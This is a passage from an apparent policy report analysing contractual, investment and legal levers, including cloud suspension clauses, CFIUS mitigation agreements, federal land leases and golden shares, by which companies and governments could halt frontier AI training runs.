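CoreWeave may not look at anything that OpenAI uploads, creates or stores on the machines, except as far as the law or a binding government demand requires. The ban covers training data, code and model weights. CoreWeave must give OpenAI written notice before it looks, and must help OpenAI seek a court order to keep the material confidential. Under the agreement, CoreWeave also has "no obligation (or right)" to check the data for legal problems. Meta's agreement has almost the same sentence but leaves out "(or right)".

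CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI lets it collect statistics about the performance of its service, such as error rates and how much capacity is in use, but not in enough detail to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. Its contract with Meta lets it monitor how Meta uses the service and keep technical records for its own business purposes. Neither contract gives CoreWeave a general right to audit a training run.

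The customers have more power to inspect CoreWeave. OpenAI may test CoreWeave's security by trying to break into its systems, as long as it hands over the results. Meta may cut off CoreWeave's access to its data if it reasonably decides that CoreWeave has violated the agreement.

If CoreWeave's staff noticed something alarming, the company could not freely tell a safety institute. The confidentiality terms in its agreement with OpenAI cover anything CoreWeave learns "through inspection or observation" and should recognize as confidential. CoreWeave can disclose this information when a court or government body compels it to, but the agreement has no exception for voluntary warnings about public safety. Whistleblower laws may protect employees who report a danger, but not necessarily the company.

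### Power cuts and wrongful shutdowns

Both agreements have force majeure clauses. OpenAI's covers electrical outages and "government actions or restrictions", but only if the event was unforeseeable and CoreWeave could not reasonably get around it. If the event lasts 30 consecutive days, OpenAI may cancel the affected order and get back what it paid in advance. These clauses would protect CoreWeave if a utility cut its power, but they don't let CoreWeave itself cut the power over fears about what OpenAI is training.

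If CoreWeave switched OpenAI off without a right to do so, OpenAI could sue for damages and ask a New York court to order CoreWeave to restore service. Neither the cap on damages nor the exclusion of lost revenue applies to "willful misconduct", and it is unclear whether a shutdown for safety reasons would count. In a 1994 case between Metropolitan Life and the software company Noble Lowndes, New York's highest court held that similar words covered truly harmful conduct but not every deliberate breach. CoreWeave could cite that case, but its managers would be risking the company's survival on the outcome.

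### The standard terms of the largest clouds

Ordinary customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud accept standard terms that give the operator much more power. AWS may suspend a customer immediately on notice if it determines that the customer has breached the agreement or that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or any third party. It may also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice.

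Google usually asks a customer to correct a violation of its acceptable use policy, and may suspend service if the customer has not done so within 24 hours. It can act immediately if the customer's use could harm its network or if the law requires it. Microsoft promises to suspend only as much of a service as reasonably necessary, and to give reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately.

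An operator could plausibly use terms like these, especially AWS's clause on risks to third parties, to stop a training run it believed to be dangerous. But the general acceptable use policies forbid things like crime, hacking and spam, and do not limit the size of a training run or require the customer to test a model for dangerous abilities. All three companies also broadly promise not to look at customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law, so they would seldom know of a reason to act.

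### Why large customers get better terms

A small customer that AWS suspends by mistake can usually wait a day for an explanation, but a developer that has rented tens of thousands of chips for one training run loses a lot of money every hour they are idle and may not find replacements. *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026), a guide to these contracts by the law firm WilmerHale, advises customers and operators to consider how hard facilities are to replace when they negotiate termination rights.

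The operator may also need the customer badly. In March 2025, CoreWeave announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion, about six times its 2024 revenue. Giving up the right to suspend OpenAI probably made the contract more attractive to OpenAI and to CoreWeave's lenders, who rely on customers' payments.

Meta is far larger than OpenAI, so size alone doesn't explain the difference between the two agreements. Meta also has its own data centers to fall back on, and it signed earlier. The type of service probably matters too, because an operator that manages the customer's software needs more access to it, while a bare-metal operator can let the customer control nearly everything inside the machines.

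A shortage of chips can shift bargaining power back to the operator. SpaceX negotiated terms that let it easily end its agreement with Anthropic, which wanted a lot of computing power quickly.

### SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in May before selling shares to the public, disclosed the three-year deal, its monthly fee of $1.25 billion and its 90-day notice clause. The passage that Willison quotes also shows that SpaceX rents capacity at its Colossus II site to Anthropic while training its own model, Grok 5, there.

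A week later, however, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need it back at some point", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* notes that SpaceX's May filing did not mention a six-month lease. The final prospectus in June largely resolved the conflict by adding an initial three months before either company could give notice. Those three months plus the 90-day notice period come to about 180 days.

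According to *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the investor newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), the SEC's staff then asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements themselves. SpaceX replied that it did not have to, partly because it did not depend on them. It said it could easily find other customers for the chips, and either company could leave "without adverse contractual consequences". The easy exit helped SpaceX keep the rest of the contract private, including any clauses about acceptable use or suspension.

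Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes later amendments to these agreements, which are now worth up to $120.5 billion. Payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Either company can give 90 days' notice to terminate an agreement only after its initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. By Cape Fear Advisors' reading, the earliest possible exits are in early April and at the end of May.

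As of early December 2026, SpaceX therefore cannot yet use the notice clause. Once it can, the clause will affect much more computing than it did in May. Three months of fees at the full rate come to $9.3 billion, nearly as much as the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

In a post in May, Musk also claimed a faster power, writing that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reports that the deal's announcement did not mention this right and that it is unclear whether the contract includes it. If it does, the right's value would depend on who decides what counts as harm, what evidence they need, and how soon SpaceX may act. A competitor could easily abuse a clause that let it decide alone.

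### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's October filing also shows how hard it would be for a developer to leave its suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion in promised cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. Chip leases could bring the total to $750 billion. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion for future compute and infrastructure. The totals differ because they count different kinds of commitment.

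Anthropic must pay much of this money even if it does not use the machines. If it paused training for safety reasons, it would save little unless it could find other work for the chips or someone to take them over. A government order to pause might not reduce what a customer owes either. Under CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, for example, force majeure doesn't excuse OpenAI from paying for service that CoreWeave provides. If a regulator stopped OpenAI's training run while CoreWeave kept the machines available, OpenAI would probably still owe the fees.

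Other commitments are less firm. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines the version that Anthropic filed on November 2, which put its total commitments at about $895 billion, slightly less than EconoTimes reported. About $213.8 billion of this is for arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier getting financing, facilities or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of Lambda's deal with Anthropic will end unless Lambda secures a lease on a building. A landlord or lender that has no contract with Anthropic could therefore prevent it from getting this capacity by refusing to deal with Lambda.

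These conditions can affect who gets compute in the future, but they don't let anyone stop the machines that Anthropic already uses. Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of the conditional amount before October 2027.

### Microsoft loses its say over where OpenAI computes

A cloud provider can also control a developer by being its only supplier. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, when it invested $1 billion in the company. In 2024, OpenAI got the use of Oracle's machines through a three-way arrangement that extended Microsoft's Azure platform to Oracle's data centers. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to run its computing anywhere else, though Microsoft could not dictate what OpenAI trained.

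The companies loosened this arrangement in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity over new capacity for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI go to another cloud company only after Microsoft had a chance to provide the capacity itself. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up that right, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A few days later, OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with AWS.

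The October agreement still required OpenAI to run some of its products for software developers on Azure. A further amendment in April 2026 let OpenAI offer all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains an important supplier. If it had suspended OpenAI in 2023, OpenAI would have had almost no alternative supplier, but today it could continue much of its work on machines from Oracle, CoreWeave, AWS and others.

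This makes OpenAI less vulnerable to a supplier that abuses its position. It also makes OpenAI harder to stop through its cloud contracts, because several companies would now have to act together, each under a different contract.

### AWS and Parler

Cloud companies have cut off customers over how those customers used the service. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told the social network Parler that it would suspend its account the next night. AWS had reported 98 posts that it believed encouraged violence, and it did not think Parler could remove such posts effectively. Parler went offline when AWS carried out the suspension.

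Parler asked a federal court in Seattle to order AWS to restore the service, arguing that AWS had to give it 30 days to fix any breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on January 21. The contract allowed AWS to suspend or terminate service immediately after a breach, and Parler had not denied that it was violating the contract when AWS acted. The decision concerned only a temporary order, and Parler later dropped the federal case and sued in a state court. Still, the case shows that an operator with a clear contractual right can act within about a day and keep the service off while the dispute continues.

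Under OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, violating the acceptable use policy is not a ground for suspension or termination, so CoreWeave would probably have lost the argument that AWS won.

Anyone could read Parler's posts, so AWS also had evidence of a kind that an operator would rarely have about a training run. Parler returned in February with a smaller hosting company. A frontier developer would have more trouble finding a new supplier for a large training run, but much less trouble finding one to run a single copy of a finished model.

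### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review for Microsoft had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking the company's terms.

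Microsoft ordered a new review, which found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the amount of storage Israel's defense ministry used in the Netherlands. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Microsoft's other work for the ministry continued.

The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages between employees. They did not look at the customer's data, because Microsoft had promised to keep it private. So an operator can learn enough to enforce its terms without opening a customer's files, at least once someone has told it what to look for. In this case journalists did that, using leaked documents and interviews.

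The cut-off came seven weeks after the story, and by then, according to The Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center. That delay may be acceptable for a company that wants to stop taking part in something it considers wrong, but it would be too long to stop someone from copying model weights, which take up far less space than the recordings did.

### A right to suspend is not a duty

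AWS and Microsoft each chose to act. Their terms allowed them to cut off the customer but did not require it, and no outsider could have enforced the terms if they had done nothing. American law also does not generally make a company responsible for preventing harm by its customers just because it can. Operators have good commercial reasons to leave their largest customers alone, so they may not use their right to suspend service when it matters most.

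A law or court order can require a cloud operator to suspend service to a customer. OpenAI's agreement lets CoreWeave do so without breaching the contract when a valid order requires it. Such an order takes the decision away from a company that would lose money by suspending its customer, and it protects that company from a lawsuit by the customer.

The companies could also write a duty into the contract, such as requiring CoreWeave to halt a particular cluster within an hour if a named public agency certifies that a training run has broken a safety law. The clause would need to protect CoreWeave from liability if the agency was wrong, and to let OpenAI save a copy of the model under agreed security. It would also need to override the transition period and the ban on sharing information. OpenAI's current terms would prevent most of this, and OpenAI has little commercial reason to change them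 unless a government, insurer or lender insists.

SpaceX can give notice to end an agreement without a reason, but Anthropic keeps the machines for 90 days. An emergency stop needs a reason and must work faster, before the harm occurs. It can also be temporary and limited to one job, whereas ending an agreement would remove all the capacity under it, including machines that serve ordinary users.

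### Developers that own their machines

One objection to relying on cloud contracts is that some developers don't need them. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, which mostly use their parent companies' machines, accounted for about 52% of the compute used by the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. A parent company can write rules for its own laboratory, but it can also waive them whenever it likes, with no outside operator to object.

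The objection is largely right. CoreWeave has some rights over the compute it rents to Meta, but Meta could move a suspended job to its own data centers. Google could refuse service to Anthropic and continue to train its own models on the same kind of chips. If cloud companies imposed strict safety terms only on their customers, they would burden rival developers but not themselves.

Strict terms might also encourage developers to leave the cloud, and Anthropic Direct is already a step in this direction. But leaving would take time and a lot of money, as OpenAI found when it tried to build its own data centers in 2025. Safety terms in cloud contracts could therefore affect OpenAI and Anthropic for some years. For Google, Meta and SpaceX, a government would have to impose the same conditions by law.

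## States as investors and landlords

A state can make laws for every data center on its territory without owning any of them. When it invests abroad, usually through a sovereign wealth fund that manages public money, it has only the rights that come with its stake, which range from a share of the profits to full control of a company.

### Five kinds of stake

The table shows what each kind of stake usually gives a state, and what the state could do if it were worried about a training run at the company.

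| Stake | What the state gets | What it could do about a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Passive interest in a fund | A share of the profits and financial reports | Nothing |
| Minority share with information rights | Votes in proportion to its shares, and agreed reports | Learn about the run, if the reports cover it |
| Board seat | One vote on the board, and the board's papers | Argue and vote against the run |
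| Veto share | The power to block listed decisions | Block the run, if the list includes it |
| Outright ownership | The power to choose the board and management | Have the company stop |

The last column assumes that the company is an AI developer. A state that wholly owns a data center company has only that company's rights against its tenants, which are usually a landlord's rights.

The size of a stake is a poor guide to its power. A fund that owns 7% of a company and can cancel major contracts may have more power over it than a fund that owns 20% and has promised to stay passive.

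### MGX's investments

Abu Dhabi launched the investment company MGX with the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that MGX has backed three competitors, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It helped lead a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, joined another of $65 billion, and bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026. By November 19, MGX had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic. That gain equals about 2% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in the second round, but MGX's whole stake is worth more because the gain excludes what MGX paid.

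MGX has not announced a board seat or a veto at any of the three developers, and its ordinary votes give it little influence. Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic wanted to protect its founders from outside shareholder pressure. Under Anthropic's October prospectus, a company of the seven co-founders gets a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors, which a separate trust controls. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

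Ithildin's *Stargate LLC*, a web page that summarizes press reports, puts MGX's share of the Stargate joint venture at about 10%, for roughly $7 billion. This share has given MGX very little to control since the venture stalled.

MGX gained a more direct interest in compute in July 2026, when it bought all of Aligned Data Centers' equity together with BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and a fund called the AI Infrastructure Partnership. The deal valued the company at about $40 billion, including debt. Aligned Data Centers (2026) reported 51 campuses and more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, some of it not yet built. Together the buyers can replace Aligned's directors and managers, set its budget or sell it. They kept the existing management and promised Aligned "operational independence", but they have not published how they divided the shares or the board seats. MGX alone might be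 able to veto important decisions, or it might have only a minority vote.

Other states have a financial interest in Aligned. MGX founded AIP with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Kirkland & Ellis (2025) lists the Kuwait Investment Authority and Singapore's Temasek as AIP's financial anchor investors. Such investors are often passive, but Milbank (2026) advised the Kuwaiti authority's infrastructure company, Wren House, on the Aligned purchase itself, which suggests that Kuwait may have a larger role.

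In France, MGX plans to develop up to 3 gigawatts of capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral, which will get priority access. Before a site is built, investors can negotiate agreements like this one that determine who will use its compute.

### Humain and Stargate UAE

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched the AI company Humain in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. Humain develops data centers in Saudi Arabia and decides which customers to serve, and the state has an owner's power over the company. In the United States, Humain is a small investor. It invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026, shortly before SpaceX acquired xAI in a merger that valued the two companies at about $1.25 trillion. Humain's stake was converted into SpaceX shares worth well under 1% of the combined value.

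The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a much stronger position at Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, a separate project from the American Stargate joint venture. G42 announced it in May 2025 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco, as part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) on the UAE President's website. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The agreement also includes UAE investment in Stargate infrastructure in the United States.

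G42 is paying for the Stargate UAE buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data center, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* names Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, as the developer. The partners have not announced who will own the chips, which need American export licenses.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the landlord in Abu Dhabi. The owners of the Abilene buildings in Texas need a court order or a contractual right to interfere with Oracle's machines, whereas Tahnoon holds high office in the government that has jurisdiction over the Abu Dhabi site. G42 could probably stop the machines there, but it could not easily use them for its own work because OpenAI and Oracle would still have the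 passwords and the management software.

Foreign investors can also get rights in Gulf companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and received a board seat, which went to its president, Brad Smith. The seat gives Microsoft a vote and access to the board's papers, but not control of the company.

### What CFIUS counts as control

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign deals for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs it. CFIUS can clear a deal, put conditions on it or refer it to the president, who can prohibit it or order the buyer to sell.

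eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity". The investor need not use this power or own a majority. Important matters include closing a research facility, ending significant contracts, approving the budget, and setting the rules for handling secret technical information. These are the kinds of decision that a foreign state would need to influence if it wanted to stop a training run or get hold of a model.

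In the regulation's examples, a foreign fund with 7% of the votes controls an American company if it can also end the company's significant contracts, and an investor with 9% has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and standard minority protections does not have control, assuming no other relevant facts. Standard protections include the power to block a sale of nearly all the company's assets, because such vetoes protect the value of a stake without giving the investor a say in running the business.

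In the partnership examples, a general partner with only a 2% stake controls a fund if it makes all the important decisions. If two passive partners gain vetoes over major investments and the right to choose the fund's representatives on company boards, CFIUS treats them as having control too. A similar agreement among Aligned's buyers could therefore give MGX control in the legal sense even if BlackRock owned more.

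CFIUS can review a "covered transaction". The statute, in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, lists several kinds:

- a merger or acquisition that could give a foreign person control of an American business
- a smaller investment in a business with critical infrastructure, critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets nonpublic technical information, a board or observer seat, or a say in certain decisions
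- a purchase or lease of land at a port or near a sensitive government site
- a change in an existing investor's rights that would give it control or the powers listed for smaller investments
- a deal that the parties designed to evade review

If Anthropic later gave MGX a board seat, that change could bring MGX's earlier investment under CFIUS review. The law also covers transfers after a bankruptcy or default, so CFIUS might review a foreign lender's attempt to take over an American data center company.

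An ordinary minority share in a data center may not be subject to review. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to check whether a site is near a listed military installation or at a landing point for submarine cables, since either could make an investment reviewable. Most filings are voluntary, but a state-owned investor must generally file before it acquires a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business, which eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets at 25% of the votes.

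The law also has an exception for passive investors in funds. A foreign limited partner can sit on a fund's advisory committee without making the fund's smaller investments reviewable if an American general partner manages the fund and the foreign partner cannot control its decisions or see nonpublic technical information. A passive investor can therefore put billions of dollars into a fund without triggering CFIUS review.

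### Mitigation agreements

When a deal creates a risk, CFIUS can negotiate a mitigation agreement with the parties or impose conditions on them. It may do this only if other laws are inadequate, the agreement or conditions would resolve the risk, and the government can verify and enforce them.

CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists conditions that would suit a data center or an AI developer. Companies had to separate computer networks, limit access to certain technology, keep equipment in the United States, or get the government's agreement before moving stored data. Some had to notify or get approval from a security officer, an outside monitor or the government before foreign nationals visited. CFIUS can also require a completely passive investor to give its voting rights to a trustee or proxy holder.

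A company under an agreement often has to appoint a security officer, and sometimes a security director or a board observer. CFIUS expects them to act in what they reasonably believe is the national security interest of the United States, and to be available to meet officials without other company representatives. Agreements may also require outside audits and let officials inspect the premises. CoreWeave, by contrast, promised OpenAI that it would not look at OpenAI's data or freely disclose what it learned.

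CFIUS uses these powers sparingly. It cleared 15 deals with mitigation agreements in 2025, about 7% of the notices it received, and adopted some kind of condition in 25 cases. About 15% of transactions required mitigation in 2023, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026). Investors from the UAE filed 61 notices between 2023 and 2025, but CFIUS does not publish which of them led to agreements. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025, and its agencies made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. The drop in visits was mostly a return to earlier levels, because 2024 was an unusual peak (MLex, 2026).

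CFIUS can penalize a violation by up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (Alvarez & Marsal, 2025). A U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) rule raised the $5 million figure from $250,000 in December 2024. For a company like Aligned, the maximum would be in the billions. The largest penalty CFIUS had announced by the end of 2024 was $60 million, against T-Mobile. A&O Shearman found no sign of any penalties in 2025, although inspectors had found violations.

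CFIUS can also reopen its review after a serious violation or seek a court order. Enforcement may be slow. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell the American company Jupiter Systems, and the Justice Department sued seven months later to enforce the order. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) reports that the department called the suit the first of its kind.

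### Could an agreement make a developer report or halt training?

A duty to report training runs would resemble duties that CFIUS already imposes. An agreement with CFIUS could require a developer to tell its security officer before starting a run above a certain number of FLOP, keep records of the chips it used, and let an outside auditor check them. If the foreign investor might try to copy the model, CFIUS would have a good reason to ask for these terms.

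CFIUS has also discussed a shutdown clause. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, negotiated a draft agreement in 2022. According to TikTok, it would have let the government suspend the app in the United States if the companies broke certain promises. The government never accepted the draft. It later told a federal court that it could not reliably monitor TikTok's compliance, partly because the app's source code ran to about 2 billion lines. Officials would have similar trouble checking a developer's training code, although the number of chips and their electricity use are easier to measure.

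The law limits such a clause because CFIUS may address only risks that arise from the transaction. A halt would fit that limit if the foreign investor gained access to the model during training. It would be harder to justify if the model were dangerous for reasons unrelated to the investor, because the danger would be the same if every shareholder were American. A company might accept a broader clause to get its deal approved but could later dispute it in court.

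An agreement with CFIUS also binds only the parties to the deal, which for Aligned are the buyers and the data center company. A developer that rents from Aligned is not a party, so CFIUS would have to make Aligned put the duty into its leases. When MGX buys shares in a developer, the developer is directly involved, but CFIUS may have no power over the purchase if the shares bring no control, board seat or access to information. The deals that CFIUS can most easily review may therefore give it the least access to training runs.

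A CFIUS review normally takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it generally can't reopen the case unless the parties misled it or seriously broke an agreement. If a developer started to worry officials two years after a clean approval, CFIUS could not act until another covered transaction came along.

Under its current America First Investment Policy, the Trump administration also discourages permanent duties and prefers actions that companies can finish "within a specific time". A duty to report every large training run would conflict with that preference because it would have no end date.

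### Federal land

When the US government provides the land for a data center, it can set conditions even if no foreign investor is involved. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for frontier data centers. Developers would have had to meet security standards and help the government assess the national security risks of models they developed there. Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and replaced it with one that promotes data centers on federal land but focuses on faster permits.

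In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management approved the first AI data center on the public land it manages. Groetzinger (2026), in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, explains that the bureau amended an existing right-of-way, a permit to use public land for a specific purpose, without a new environmental review or public comment period. Groetzinger works for the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that questions whether this was legal. More sites may follow. EconoTimes' *Group Counts 35 Data Center Cases on U.S. Public Land* (2026) reports that the group found 35 active data center cases in six states, 17 of which appeared to be applications for whole campuses.

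A right-of-way could give the government an unusually fast way to stop a data center. Federal law lets the government suspend or end the right-of-way if the holder breaks its terms, normally after a hearing. If the violation threatens public health or safety, the government can stop the activity first and hold the hearing later. If the terms included a condition about training, the government could use this power to stop a dangerous training run, though the company might argue that land law does not cover the software on its machines.

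A lease of military land must let the military department revoke it at any time, unless the department's secretary decides that omitting this clause would serve national defense or the public interest. Lenders would be reluctant to finance an expensive data center campus that the government could close at will, so developers have good reason to ask for that exception.

These powers cover only sites on federal land. A developer that dislikes the conditions can lease private land, unless the federal site has electricity or permits that it can't get elsewhere.

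### Government shares

In August 2025, the US government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants that Intel had won but not yet received. The government got no board seat or special information rights, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. This option may discourage Intel from selling the factories, but it gives the government no say over who uses Intel's chips.

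The government's share in US Steel is much more powerful. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the government received a single "golden share" with a veto over specified decisions. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, transfer production abroad or close certain plants early. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but dropped the plan after the administration threatened to use the veto.

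A golden share in an AI developer could require the government's consent before the developer starts a training run above a certain size or releases a model. A veto blocks new decisions, so it may not stop a run that has already started. To cover those runs, the share would have to require fresh consent at regular stages or include a separate power to order a stop. A badly drafted share could even be used to keep a run going, much as the government used its veto in Illinois to keep a plant running.

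Nippon Steel accepted these terms because it needed approval for the purchase. OpenAI needs no such approval to operate, so the government would have to offer it something else or change the law. Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Without special rights, a 5% stake would bring the government money but no power to stop a model. It would also give the government a financial reason to let the companies keep growing.

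### Do foreign funds control American AI?

MGX has invested in three leading American developers and a large data center company, and Humain, Kuwait and Singapore have invested too. These stakes would give states control only if they carried the right to make decisions, and there is little evidence that they do at the developers. For example, Anthropic could go ahead with a training run even if MGX voted all its Anthropic shares against it.

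The case is stronger at Aligned, which MGX and its partners own outright, but as landlords they have only limited rights against the tenants. An owner with bad intentions might plant surveillance equipment or sabotage the cooling. CFIUS can impose conditions to prevent both, but nobody outside the deal can check whether it did.

Developers need so much money that foreign funds can influence them without formal rights. In a 2025 memo to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that Gulf investors could gain "soft power" through the implicit promise to invest again. He thought Anthropic should take the money and refuse any demands that came with it. Refusing is easier for a company with other willing investors than for one that must raise tens of billions of dollars in a falling market. CFIUS can do little about this pressure because a threat not to invest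 again is not a transaction it can review.

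## Which state's law reaches a data center

Courts and police in the United Arab Emirates have power over every machine in the country, whoever owns it, although MGX's shares give the UAE little influence over American developers. The United States can claim authority over some of the same machines because American companies operate them or designed their chips.

### Location, nationality and the origin of chips

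International law recognizes several bases on which a state may make rules. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its territory and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. Location is the strongest basis for authority over a data center because the state can send in police or inspectors, or order the local utility to cut off the electricity.

Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, so the United States can tell Microsoft what to do with its servers in Ireland. But large companies often run foreign sites through local subsidiaries, and a company usually has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary is an Irish company, though the US government can still pressure it through orders to its American parent.

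The origin of the chips is a more contested basis for jurisdiction. American export rules apply to many advanced chips wherever they are, but other governments have long objected that goods have no nationality. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying the Soviet Union with oil and gas equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that international law gave the United States no authority over people abroad merely because they held American goods or technology. A Dutch court then ordered Sensor Nederland, an American company's Dutch subsidiary, to deliver equipment despite the ban. The United States lifted the restrictions that November.

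A state can also regulate the developer instead of the data center. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, even if they trained those models elsewhere. This gives European officials some authority over OpenAI but not over the data center it uses in Abilene, Texas.

### Why a claim is not yet control

A state may have the right to make a rule but no way to enforce it. Its officers can't act in another country without that country's consent, so it has to put pressure on people and property within its reach, for example by fining a parent company or prosecuting its managers.

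Microsoft will rent capacity to OpenAI at the Stargate site in Narvik. Norway could close the building if Norwegian law allowed it, but it could not make OpenAI delete copies of its models in Texas. The US government can't send marshals to Narvik, but it could order Microsoft's headquarters to cut off the service, which Microsoft's engineers could probably do remotely. That might be faster than anything Norway could do, though the US government would need a statute authorizing the order.

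A Norwegian court might meanwhile order Microsoft to keep the machines running. Microsoft would then have to disobey one of the two governments, and would probably compare the penalties. The EU's blocking statute addresses such conflicts by forbidding European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Many European companies left Iran anyway after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, because they could not risk losing American banks and customers.

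*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system and act on it. Norway has legal authority over the Narvik site, but Microsoft and OpenAI are in a much better position to see what the machines are doing.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

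The nationality principle helps the US government only where American companies run the machines. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often they do. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", and searched by hand where the answer was unclear. They recorded details from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed every entry themselves. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of recorded investment. They used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity because few projects disclose how many chips they have.

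| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run less than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for about half of the investment because they are the largest. The American share of investment could range from 48%, if none of the unidentified operators are American, to 84%, if all of them are. Many of the projects with no identified operator were still being planned and may not have chosen one.

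Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute, which is the 54% they place on American soil plus 48% of the remaining 46%. This total is less reliable than the table. The 54% comes from Synergy Research Group, a market research company, and measures only hyperscale data center capacity, which leaves out many smaller sites and government supercomputers. The search for "sovereign" projects may also have missed ordinary commercial data centers, many of which American companies run.

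The study's definition of an operator is also broad, and includes Equinix, an American company that mainly rents space to customers who bring their own servers. The US government could order Equinix to cut the power to a hall in Frankfurt, but Equinix would usually have no access to the software on its customers' machines.

The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE and Humain. Stargate UAE would count as American-operated because OpenAI and Oracle will run it, while data centers that Humain runs in Saudi Arabia would count as domestic. New construction in the Gulf could therefore have moved the American-operated share in either direction.

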